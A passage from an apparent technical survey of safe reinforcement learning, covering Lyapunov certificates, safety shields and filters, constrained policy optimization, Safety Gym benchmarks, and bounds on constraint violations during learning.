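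This allowance is finite only because Garcelon and colleagues assume that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. The regret bound of Jaksch and colleagues requires only that *some* policy can do so. The stronger assumption rules out states with no way back, such as a broken robot or a dead patient. It also rules out a policy that stays in the basement when a way out exists. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration without resets is possible under a weaker assumption.

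Even under this assumption, the agent may need to follow the baseline for about √T steps. If each episode has a fixed length and starts from the same state, the problem is much closer to a bandit, and the number of baseline episodes grows only as log T.

In a simulated warehouse, where the agent decided each month how many items to order, the conservative learner met its constraint in all 100 runs of 70,000 steps. An unconstrained learner often broke the constraint early, especially when α was small. A warehouse fits the assumption well, since customers eventually buy the surplus from a bad order.

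## Lyapunov functions and shields, from 2017

Garcelon and colleagues had to assume that every policy eventually leads back from any state. Control engineers usually make a weaker assumption, that one known controller can bring the system back, at least from states near its target. They use a Lyapunov function to work out how far from the target this controller still succeeds.

### A quantity that always falls

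A Lyapunov function v gives every state a number, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Under the chosen controller, the number has to fall at every step:

v(next state) < v(present state).

Suppose a two-wheeled robot has to balance upright, and let v be its tilt in degrees, ignoring how fast it is tipping. If the controller reduces every tilt of up to 10 degrees, a robot that starts within 10 degrees never tilts further than that and eventually stands upright. The states x with v(x) ≤ c form a level set. If v falls everywhere in a level set, the system cannot leave it. Engineers call such a set a region of attraction because a system that starts in it always ends up at the target.

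This test reduces a question about the whole future to a question about one step. A system can be unable to avoid failure before it has failed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a wall, will hit it if it needs 40 metres to stop. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) therefore define safety through forward invariant sets, which a system never leaves once inside. A system is safe if it starts in an invariant set that contains no unsafe state.

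### Enlarging the region by experiment

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) let a learner enlarge a region of attraction without leaving it. They split the dynamics into a known part and an error that a GP learns from data. The algorithm repeats four steps.

It first certifies a level set. If the GP predicts the next state μ(x,u) after action u in state x, with uncertainty σ(x,u), then v at the next state is at most

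v(μ(x,u)) + L·β·σ(x,u),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of v and β sets the width of the confidence interval. The controller passes the test at x if this bound is below v(x). A computer can only check a finite grid of states, so the bound must be lower by an extra margin that covers the states in between.

The learner then explores inside the level set, where it may try any action whose worst predicted result is still in the set. Suppose the balancing robot has a certified limit of 10 degrees and is tilting by 6. If the GP predicts that an untested motor command will increase the tilt to 8 degrees, give or take 1.5, the robot is allowed to try it, because the tilt could reach 9.5 degrees at most and the controller can recover from there. From a tilt of 8 degrees, the same command might lead to 11.5, so the robot is not allowed to try it. Among the permitted actions, the algorithm chooses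 the one with the most uncertain result.

Each measurement refines the model, which may allow a larger level set. At first, the GP might predict that the controller reduces a tilt of 12 degrees to 11, give or take 1.5. The tilt could then rise to 12.5, so the test fails. If more data narrow the uncertainty to 0.5, the new tilt is at most 11.5. Once the controller passes at every tilt between 10 and 12, the limit rises to 12. The algorithm can also change the controller to enlarge the level set, and go back to the old controller if the level set shrinks.

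The theorem resembles SafeOpt's. With probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run, no exploratory action takes the system out of the true region of attraction. After a finite number of measurements, the algorithm has also explored everything it could certify if it knew the next value of v to within ε. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, known Lipschitz constants, a bound on the RKHS norm of the model error, a suitable Lyapunov function and an initial controller that works in some small region.

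Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor has to keep upright. The motor was too weak to save the pole beyond a certain angle. The initial model used too low a mass and no friction, so the first controller pushed too gently and worked only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the algorithm had trained a neural network controller with a much larger certified region, which lay inside the true one. The pole never fell, and control improved greatly.

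This is good evidence that a rough model can be enough to start with. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the experiment fixed β at 2, as the drone flights did, instead of using the theoretical width. The practical version also does not guarantee full exploration. The grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 values per state variable, a pendulum, which has two variables, needs 10,000 grid points, while a robot arm with six joints has twelve variables and would need 10²⁴.

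### A cost allowance for every state

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a Lyapunov function for a different purpose, which is to enforce the limit on expected total cost in a CMDP. Here L(s) is an allowance: the highest expected cost that the agent may still incur from state s onwards. A policy π is permitted if, in every state s,

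Σₐ π(a|s)·[c(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a)·L(s′)] ≤ L(s),

where the inner sum runs over the next states s′, and if L(s₀) ≤ d in the starting state s₀. In words, the expected cost of the present step plus the expected allowance afterwards must not exceed the present allowance. Applying this condition step by step from s₀ shows that the expected total cost is at most d.

Once L is fixed, the planner can choose the actions in each state separately instead of deciding them all at once.

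To construct L, Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy that already meets the limit. They calculate its expected cost from every state, then distribute the unused part of the limit over the episode. In the simplest version, every step gets the same extra allowance:

ε = (d − expected cost of the baseline)/(expected number of steps).

In each state, the new policy may then exceed the baseline's allowance for that state by at most ε.

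The delivery robot reaches the stair landing on half its trips, each crossing has an expected cost of 0.02, and the limit is 0.01 per trip. The baseline policy always turns back at the landing and takes the lift, at no cost. If a trip has two steps, ε is 0.005, so the robot may cross on a quarter of its visits to the landing. This policy has an expected cost of 0.0025 per trip and becomes the new baseline. Distributing the remaining 0.0075 lets the robot cross on 44 percent of its visits. Further rounds bring it closer to always crossing, which has an expected cost equal to the limit.

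Every policy in this sequence meets the limit, whereas learners that enforce the limit through an adjustable penalty may break it during training. The guarantee assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities. Versions with neural networks estimate the allowances, so their safety depends on how accurate those estimates are. Chow and colleagues also prove that the permitted policies include an optimal one if the baseline is close enough to optimal, but checking that condition requires knowing roughly what the optimal policy is.

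In planning tests on a grid of 625 squares with known dynamics, one version of the method stayed within the limit at every obstacle density and performed well. A method that penalized cost began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser.

The robot in the example still crosses the stairs every time it reaches them. A level set in the 2017 method contains each trajectory, whereas an allowance controls only the average over many trajectories.

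### Filters with a backup plan

Engineers can put a filter between the learner and the machine instead of building safety into the learner. The filter lets safe actions through and replaces the others, usually with the closest safe action.

One kind of filter uses a barrier function b, which is zero or positive on an invariant safe set and negative outside it. Schoellig and colleagues give the condition

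b(next state) − b(present state) ≥ −α(b(present state)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. If α(r) = 0.2r, the margin b can shrink by at most a fifth per step, so it never becomes negative. For the car, b could be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. With 50 metres to go and a stopping distance of 40, the margin is 10 metres, and the filter permits any action that leaves a margin of at least 8 after the next step. The learner can drive fast on an open road but has to brake earlier and earlier as its margin shrinks.

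A predictive safety filter needs a small terminal set in which a simple controller is known to keep the system safe forever, such as the states where a robot stands almost upright. It does not need a formula for the whole safe set. For each action the learner proposes, the filter looks for a backup plan that leads from the resulting state into the terminal set within a fixed number of steps. If it finds one, the learner may act. If no new plan exists, the system follows the rest of its last plan and then switches to the terminal controller, as *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) explains. According to *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018), the essential requirement is to always know a backup controller that will satisfy the constraints at all future times.

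Predictive filters calculate from a model where the backup works, which GoSafe learns by experiment.

| Filter | How it represents the safe set | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Computes almost the largest possible set in advance, on a grid | Computing time grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Barrier function | A formula that is zero or positive on the set | Hard to find for nonlinear systems, and usually covers only part of the largest safe set |
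| Predictive safety filter | A state is safe if a backup plan exists | Has to solve a planning problem at every step |
| Model predictive shielding | A state is safe if one fixed backup controller succeeds in simulation | Rejects states that only another controller could handle |

When the model is uncertain, the backup plan has to work for every outcome the data still allow. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) constructs confidence intervals around whole predicted trajectories and requires them to end in a terminal set, which keeps the system safe with high probability throughout learning.

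Filters can be fragile at the edge of the safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can leave the system in a state with no valid plan. They add a second planning problem that tolerates some violation, so it always has a solution and steers the system back to where the original filter works. This recovery is valuable if the violation is a motor briefly running too hot, but it comes too late if the violation is a collision.

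### Shielding a water tank

Shields are filters that work with discrete states and can enforce rules about sequences of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a 100-litre hot water tank. A learner opens and closes the inflow valve and is meant to save energy, but it isn't told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

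The designers first write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. With G for "always" and X for "one second later", the tank's rule includes

G(level > 0), G(level < 100) and G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

To limit wear, the last part requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds. A matching part requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for just as long.

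They then describe what the environment might do. Up to 1 litre flows out per second. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and a closed one lets in nothing. This abstract model contains no probabilities and nothing about heating.

A computer then treats the problem as a game between the learner, which controls the valve, and an opponent that chooses the flows. It starts with the set of states that break the rule and keeps adding states from which the opponent can force the game into the set, until there are none left to add. From any remaining state, the learner can always avoid breaking the rule. The tank's game has only 602 states, so this computation is quick.

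The finished shield permits an action only if it leads to one of those remaining states for every possible flow. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres. From 93 litres the level reaches at most 99, but from 94 it could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, in which the tank can lose 3 litres, so the shield forbids closing it below 4. After an open valve's three seconds are up, it may stay open for another second only if the level is at most 97. Within these limits, the learner can experiment to find the cheapest water level.

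Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or checks the learner's choice and replaces it if necessary. In the second case, the shield has to stay in place after training, because the learner may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield replaced. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstract model, that action would make a violation possible whatever the learner did next.

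The guarantee holds only while the real system behaves as the model allows. If a new pump delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can raise the level to 102. In the game, any flow that the model excludes counts as a win for the learner, so the computation does not account for it. The guarantee also covers only what the rule specifies. This rule does not mention temperature, so the shield would do nothing about water hot enough to scald someone.

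### When some risk is unavoidable

A shield that blocks every action with any chance of harm may leave a robot in a busy warehouse unable to move. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Let p(a) be the lowest chance of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking action a, and p* the lowest such chance over all actions. The shield permits a if

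δ·p(a) ≤ p*.

The parameter δ sets how strict the shield is. At δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. If the safest action has a 1 percent risk and δ is 0.5, the agent may take actions with a risk of up to 2 percent. In the arcade game PAC-MAN and a simulated warehouse, shielded learners had fewer violations and needed far fewer episodes to learn.

This rule does not limit the total risk, because it resets at every decision. With δ = 0.5, an agent could double its lowest achievable risk each time, from 1 percent to 2, then 4, and reach 64 percent after six decisions.

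Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield of this general kind can enforce a limit on total risk without interfering with at least one safe policy. To illustrate their argument, suppose a robot is equally likely to arrive at an east or a west staircase, crossing either one carries a 2 percent risk, and the limit is 1 percent per trip. A policy that crosses only the east staircase, or only the west, has a total risk of 1 percent and is safe, but one that crosses whichever staircase it reaches has a total risk of 2 percent and is unsafe. When the robot arrives in the east, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the west. The shield must therefore either permit crossing at both staircases, which allows the unsafe policy, or forbid it at one or both, which interferes with a safe policy.

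A shield's design therefore has to include an assumption about the branches it does not observe. Heck and colleagues describe a pessimistic shield, which is designed for the worst case in those branches. It guarantees that the limit holds, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a shield that allows no risk. An optimistic shield is designed for the best case and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, with a weaker guarantee. Their third design starts from a safe shield and uses records of what agents have done to add permissions until any further permission would break the limit. It is safe and much less restrictive, but may need many records.

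Another solution is to make the agent declare its plans. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a budget of risk, which it must divide among the possible next states before it acts. The robot could assign 2 percent to the east staircase and nothing to the west, for an average of 1 percent. The shield can then permit crossing in the east and forbid it in the west. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because the proof assumes a shield without this information. The budget plays the same role as the allowance L(s), except that the agent decides how to divide it.

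### Shields built from data

Most shields need the transition probabilities that affect safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate them from samples, put a confidence interval around each one and build a shield for the worst probabilities inside the intervals. With a chosen confidence, 95 percent in the experiments, every policy the shield permits meets the safety limit in the real environment. In three simulated environments, these shields met the limit once there were enough samples to build them. Shields built as if the estimates were exact often failed to meet it when the number of samples was small or moderate.

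However, the method needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. A learner that cannot recover from a mistake cannot collect these in the real world, and in the experiments they came from a simulator. The method also requires knowing either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have, because no number of trials can rule out an outcome that might be arbitrarily rare. Even if that minimum is 1 percent, it takes about 300 trials of one action in one state to be 95 percent sure of having seen a particular possible outcome.

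Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect the data during learning instead. Their agent is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities, and it rebuilds its shield every 1,000 episodes. In a task with a dangerous gravity well, the final policies failed in about 4 percent of episodes, compared with 99.2 percent for an agent without a shield.

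How far ahead the shield looks can greatly affect the failure rate. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let it take the risky road, and the final policies failed in 40.1 percent of episodes. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the failure rate was zero.

Brorholt and colleagues also found that a cautious shield can prevent the learning that would make it less cautious, because it cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one that the agent has hardly tried. In two of the five environments, agents that always obeyed the shield settled for the first acceptable route and missed better ones. The default agent therefore ignores the shield on 5 percent of its steps and picks any action at random. This is reasonable when violations do limited harm, but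 it defeats the purpose of the shield when a single violation can be fatal.

Other recent shields don't need a full model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) combines logical safety rules with noisy sensor readings and makes an action less likely the more dangerous it appears. It assesses danger only one or a few steps ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to whole sequences of actions, such as driving to the next junction, by training a critic to estimate the chance of completing each sequence safely. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer with no loss of performance. *ProSh* (2025) also relies on a learned critic and proves a safety guarantee for deterministic environments, but the guarantee is only as good as the critic, which is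 likely to be least accurate early in training, when the agent has little experience.

### Where the model and the first controller come from

A Lyapunov certificate can fail if the bound on the model's error is wrong. Suppose the balancing robot's controller removes a fifth of the tilt at each step, while wind adds up to 1 degree. From 10 degrees, the tilt is at most 9 after the next step, so the 10-degree limit holds. If gusts can add 3 degrees, the tilt may reach 11, and the certificate no longer guarantees the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say Lyapunov functions are also hard to construct in practice, and Chow and colleagues object that earlier work designed them by hand without clear guidelines.

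Defenders can reply that engineers often have the knowledge these methods require. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a mechanical system's energy is a good candidate for a Lyapunov function, and that most physical models are accurate near the target, where the first controller has to work. In their pendulum experiment, the initial model had the wrong mass, but there was still a usable safe region. Shields can require even less knowledge. Someone designing a shield for a tank needs to know the maximum flow through a pipe, but not how the water heats up. In the experiments of Jansen and colleagues, the part of the model that mattered for safety was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model.

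The reply is convincing where physics limits the worst case, as it does for pipes, motors and brakes. Schoellig and colleagues say physical models are available for some applications but missing or inadequate for others. The reply is weaker where the danger comes from other agents. Jansen and colleagues had to watch the other robots in smaller settings to estimate how they would move in the warehouse, so their shield protects against the behaviour they observed. The reply is weakest in medicine, where doctors may have neither a reliable model of a new patient nor a backup controller that can undo a dose.

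## Safe exploration with neural networks, 2017 to 2026

A neural network can make a robot walk or steer a car from camera images, but it has too many parameters for SafeOpt to certify settings one at a time. Its designers also often lack the model that a shield or a Lyapunov function needs. Most researchers who train such networks therefore limit expected cost, as in a CMDP, and try to stay within that limit during training.

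### Small steps between policies

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. At each step, the agent runs its current policy and uses the data to estimate how each action affects future reward and cost. It then switches to the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current policy and have an estimated cost no greater than the limit d.

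CPO measures how close the new policy is to the old one by their KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. It limits this average to at most κ. If κ is 0.01 and the delivery robot's only choice is whether to cross the stair landing, one update can raise the share of visits on which it crosses from 25 percent to about 31 percent.

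The new policy has to stay close because the cost estimate relies on data from the old one. A robot that starts turning left more often may arrive at a staircase it hardly ever saw before, and the estimate takes no account of this. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error:

expected cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2κ)·γ·A/(1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, so a cost t steps in the future counts only γᵗ as much as a cost now. A is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old. If A stays the same, the permitted excess grows with the square root of κ, so an update a quarter as large halves the excess.

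With κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1, the excess is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. Reducing the excess to 1 would require a κ about 20,000 times smaller.

Achiam and colleagues also describe a stricter update that adds the worst possible error to the estimated cost before comparing it with the limit. If the estimates were exact and the first policy met the limit, every later policy would too. They rejected this version as impractical because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1. CPO takes larger steps, so some policies may break the limit. When no permitted update would bring the cost back within the limit, CPO makes one that only reduces cost and ignores reward, which is possible only if the robot has survived.

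SafeOpt limits how far the next trial can be from a known safe one, whereas CPO limits how much the probabilities of actions can change. Suppose the robot spends a tenth of its time in a state where one action is fatal, and an update raises the probability of that action from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The average divergence is only about 0.0014, well within a limit of κ = 0.01, but the robot is now ten times as likely to destroy itself on each visit to that state. The cost condition should prevent such an update, but it can do so only if the data already show that the action is dangerous.

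In simulation, Achiam and colleagues trained three robots, the most complex a simple humanoid, to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone. Two of the robots also learned to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit throughout training. A learner that adjusted a penalty on cost usually met the limit eventually but broke it during training, for example when a four-legged robot learned to run. Fixed penalties worked badly. For the four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and a penalty of 5 produced a policy that never earned any reward.

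These results show good control of average cost. CPO also drives the cost up to the limit, because taking risks can increase reward and the constraint does not penalize cost below the limit.

### Safety Gym

In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing such algorithms. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the tasks and the first results. In 18 of the tasks, a robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes at the start of every episode so that the robot can't memorize a safe route.

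Each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the experiments set a limit of 25 on its expected cost. Most robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. A learner with a cost of exactly 25 in every episode would have taken 250,000 unsafe steps by the end of training.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps, because testing only the finished policy would miss any harm the robot did while learning. They also count costs in episodes that stay within the limit, since a collision does about the same harm whether or not the episode exceeds it. They acknowledge that the average over a long run can hide a bad start.

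The results below are averages over the 18 tasks, relative to PPO. PPO and TRPO are standard learners that ignore cost. Their Lagrangian versions adjust a penalty on cost during training.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost of the final policy | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
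| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned more reward than the Lagrangian methods, but its final policies exceeded the limit on nearly every task. This contradicted the 2017 results, although Achiam co-wrote both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute the failure to approximation errors on harder tasks. They had also left out a learned predictor of failures that gave the original version some extra margin. A Lagrangian method probably copes better with such errors because it keeps raising the penalty while measurements show the policy exceeding the limit, whereas CPO recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update.

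Even the Lagrangian methods still made about a quarter as many unsafe steps as a learner that ignored safety, and they gave up most of the reward. With the four-legged robot they earned almost no reward. Ray and colleagues note that violations continue partly because a standard learner that neither models its environment nor stores old experience has to keep having accidents to learn about them.

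### What benchmarks measure now

Newer benchmarks have kept much of this design. *GUARD* (2023) builds directly on Safety Gym, and many researchers now use Safety-Gymnasium, a later suite. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that Safety-Gymnasium is designed around budgets for expected total cost, so it is an imperfect test of methods that aim for survival from step to step.

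The usual cost budget is still 25. *SGPC* (2026) uses it as the default on eight tasks, along with stricter limits of 15 and 5, and evaluates each method on 500 episodes after training. *CRAX* (2026), a faster benchmark, counts an algorithm as safe on a task if its cost is below 25. PPO-Lagrangian, a simple method that also did well in 2019, was the only CRAX baseline to meet every limit on the two harder levels.

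Performance is worse when nobody tells the agent what counts as unsafe. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a method by which the agent infers this from an expert's behaviour. On a difficult task in which a car presses buttons, the method reduced safety cost by 76 percent compared with an unconstrained learner, but the remaining cost was still about 70 per episode.

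The best recent scores are close to zero, but they describe finished policies. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the cost limit at 0, trains five policies for each environment and tests each finished policy on 300 episodes. Across 11 environments, its method's highest average cost was 0.03. This is a large improvement on a cost limit of 25, and would matter a great deal for a robot that trains in an accurate simulator, but this figure does not include accidents during training.

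Papers that track violations during training report reductions. *CAPSULE* (2026) tested its policies after every update over a million training steps and found substantially fewer violations than with competing methods. In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most violations happened early in training, and they became much rarer later. Stricter safety requirements led to more violations during training, presumably because the agent crosses a tighter boundary more often before learning where it is.

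### ActSafe: certifying policies with a learned model

An agent that learns a model of its environment can predict some accidents without causing them. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) combines such a model with SafeOpt's method of expanding a safe set, applied to a set of whole policies. The theory requires an initial set of policies known to be safe, Lipschitz constants for the cost and the dynamics, a bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, and Gaussian noise of known size.

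After each episode, the agent works out which models of the dynamics are still consistent with its data. The pessimistic cost P(π) of a policy π is its expected cost under the worst of these models. A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D is an upper bound on how much the expected costs of the two policies can differ. This is SafeOpt's rule with d − P(π′) as the margin.

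The theory permits only tiny changes to the policy. The main part of D grows with the square of the episode's length, because a slightly different action may change the agent's state at every remaining step. Suppose the limit is 25 and a known policy has a pessimistic cost of 15, which leaves a margin of 10. With 1,000 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the dynamics and noise of 0.1, a new policy's actions can differ from the old ones by only about one millionth on a scale from −1 to 1.

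At first, the agent ignores reward. Within the safe set, it picks the policy that it optimistically expects to pass through the states and actions where the model is most uncertain. Once the set is large enough, it switches to maximizing reward. As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy used has an expected cost within the limit, and the agent eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. The bound on the number of episodes grows with at least the sixth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 64 or more. Like SafeOpt's bound, it is useful mainly as proof that the search will end.

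In their experiments, As and colleagues drop the distance D and allow any policy whose own pessimistic cost is within the limit. This is still safe if the true dynamics are among the models considered. They first tested it with GP models on two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. ActSafe incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration on each task. A version that used the model's average prediction was unsafe, which is good evidence that pessimism kept ActSafe safe. Pessimism also lowered the reward somewhat.

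GPs cannot handle camera images, so As and colleagues used a group of neural networks for Safety Gym and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. They added a hand-chosen multiple of this disagreement to the predicted cost. Networks that start with random weights cannot predict danger, so every agent first collected data for 200,000 steps, or 200 full episodes, with no safety requirement. Afterwards, ActSafe broke the safety limit much less than competing methods, and only once in three harder tasks with sparse rewards.

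"Once" here means one average cost above 25, estimated from 50 episodes, not a single collision. ActSafe suggests that a real agent could collect its first data under supervision or in a simulator. This is reasonable, but safety then depends on the supervisor or the simulator while the agent knows least. All of ActSafe's tests were in simulation.

### Starting from a cautious policy

A simulator or a set of old recordings can also supply a complete policy that is safe but performs poorly. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy, called the prior, as a backup. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds up

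cost so far + pessimistic future cost of taking the action and then following the prior.

If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the cautious prior policy takes over. Suppose a racing car has a budget of 10 and has used 4, ignoring discounting. If a fast turn followed by cautious driving would use at most 5 more, the car can make the turn. If it might use 7, the cautious policy drives instead.

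The agent practises in a learned model, where crashes do no harm. A practice run ends as soon as the prior would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of what the prior would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to find routes that are more rewarding and safe enough to need no intervention. Extra reward for visiting uncertain states makes it explore while it works on the task, so it doesn't need ActSafe's separate first stage.

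The theorem assumes noise and smoothness conditions like those of ActSafe. It also assumes that the prior policy meets the limit under every model initially considered possible, and that its expected cost from every state is no higher than that of the best safe policy. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode. Wendl and colleagues also prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes when the dynamics are simple enough for the kernel. ActSafe's theorem does not bound the reward the agent loses while exploring.

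In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior on dynamics that differed from those the agent would face. SOOPER kept its average cost within the limit throughout learning in all five, and it performed at least as well as any other method that met the limit. It also stayed within the limit under a kind of noise that the theorem doesn't cover.

SOOPER was then tested on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal. The prior came from a simple simulator. In five training runs, the car roughly doubled the prior's reward and kept its average cost within the limit. The car again improved without exceeding the limit when the prior came from about ten minutes of real driving data.

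This is the strongest evidence in this group that a neural network can stay within a cost limit while it learns on a physical machine. But the car's cost depends on its energy when it hits a tyre, so a run may include several gentle bumps and still stay within the limit. A small car can also survive a bump and return to the start for the next episode.

### Fewer violations, or none

Most of these methods reduce the number of violations or keep their average cost within a budget. That is enough for a robot that sometimes knocks over a vase. If a violation is fatal, the agent has to avoid the first one, and an average over later episodes is meaningless. Kushwaha and colleagues describe how a CMDP can represent fatal violations by making any violation lead to a failure state that the agent can never leave. In Safety Gym, by contrast, a robot can continue after entering a hazard.

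The usual limit of 25 violations per episode is far too high for an agent whose mistakes cannot be undone. To keep the expected number of violations below 0.01 over 10,000 training episodes, the limit would have to be one millionth of a violation per episode, which is 25 million times lower.

Because costs are never negative, a limit of zero on expected cost allows no violations. ActSafe's pendulum had this limit and met it for ten episodes. But the theorems for ActSafe and SOOPER assume Gaussian noise, which has a small chance of pushing a system any distance. Even the most cautious pendulum controller would then have some chance of exceeding its speed limit, so no policy has an expected cost of exactly zero. Preventing every violation requires a known bound on the disturbances, as in the water tank, where the designers knew the maximum flow.

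With unbounded noise, the best available guarantee is that the chance of any violation over the agent's lifetime is very small. Neither theorem provides this for an ordinary cost budget, because δ bounds only the probability that the *expected* cost exceeds the limit. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to extend their method to high-probability limits on particular states, and to an agent that learns from a single run without resets.

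## Meeting the constraint in every episode, 2021 to 2026

SOOPER's theorem guarantees that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning. Theorists have studied the same guarantee in a simpler setting, where they can calculate how much the agent gives up to meet it. The agent has S states and A actions, few enough to keep a separate record for each state-action pair. It learns over K episodes of H steps, always from the same starting state, and at first knows neither the transition probabilities nor the costs.

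### Violations that cancel

The violation in an episode is the amount by which the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit. Over K episodes, early learners for this setting had regret and total violation that were both of order √K. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) analysed several of them in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. One, OptCMDP, considers every CMDP consistent with its data and plays the policy that looks best in the most favourable one. In the first episode, almost any policy is safe in some CMDP consistent with the data, so the agent may play a very dangerous policy. After n trials of an action, the assumed cost can still be too low by about 1/√n. The sum 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K is about 2√K, so the total violation grows like √K. Like a regret of that order, this allows about a thousand disastrous episodes in a million.

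Some learners have an even weaker guarantee, which bounds only the signed sum of violations, so an episode below the limit makes up for one above it. Crossing the stair landing earned the robot 10 points at an expected cost of 0.02, the lift earned 6 at no cost, and the best policy within the limit of 0.01 earned 8. Suppose the robot crosses on every odd trip and takes the lift on every even one. It averages 8 points and a cost of 0.01, so its total regret and total signed violation are both zero, but half its trips have twice the permitted cost. If only the excesses count, its violation over a million trips is 500,000 × 0.01 = 5,000, and this total grows in proportion to K.

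Efroni and colleagues bounded the sum of the excesses for OptCMDP, but they could bound only the signed sum for faster learners that adjust a penalty on cost. Such learners tend to swing between too much risk and too little, as the robot does here. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) designed a penalty method with a bound on the sum of the excesses themselves. That sum is of order √K, so at most about √K/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. For a million episodes and ε = 0.01, that still allows 100,000 such episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

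Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, object to letting safe episodes cancel out violations in other episodes, because avoiding a collision today does not repair yesterday's crash. Researchers still total violations both with and without cancellation. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, bound both totals and state that neither kind of bound implies safety in each episode.

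### OptPess-LP and its pessimistic test

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reduced the violation to zero with an algorithm called OptPess-LP. The agent needs a baseline policy with a known expected cost strictly below the limit. This cost is τ − d, where τ is the limit and d is the baseline's margin.

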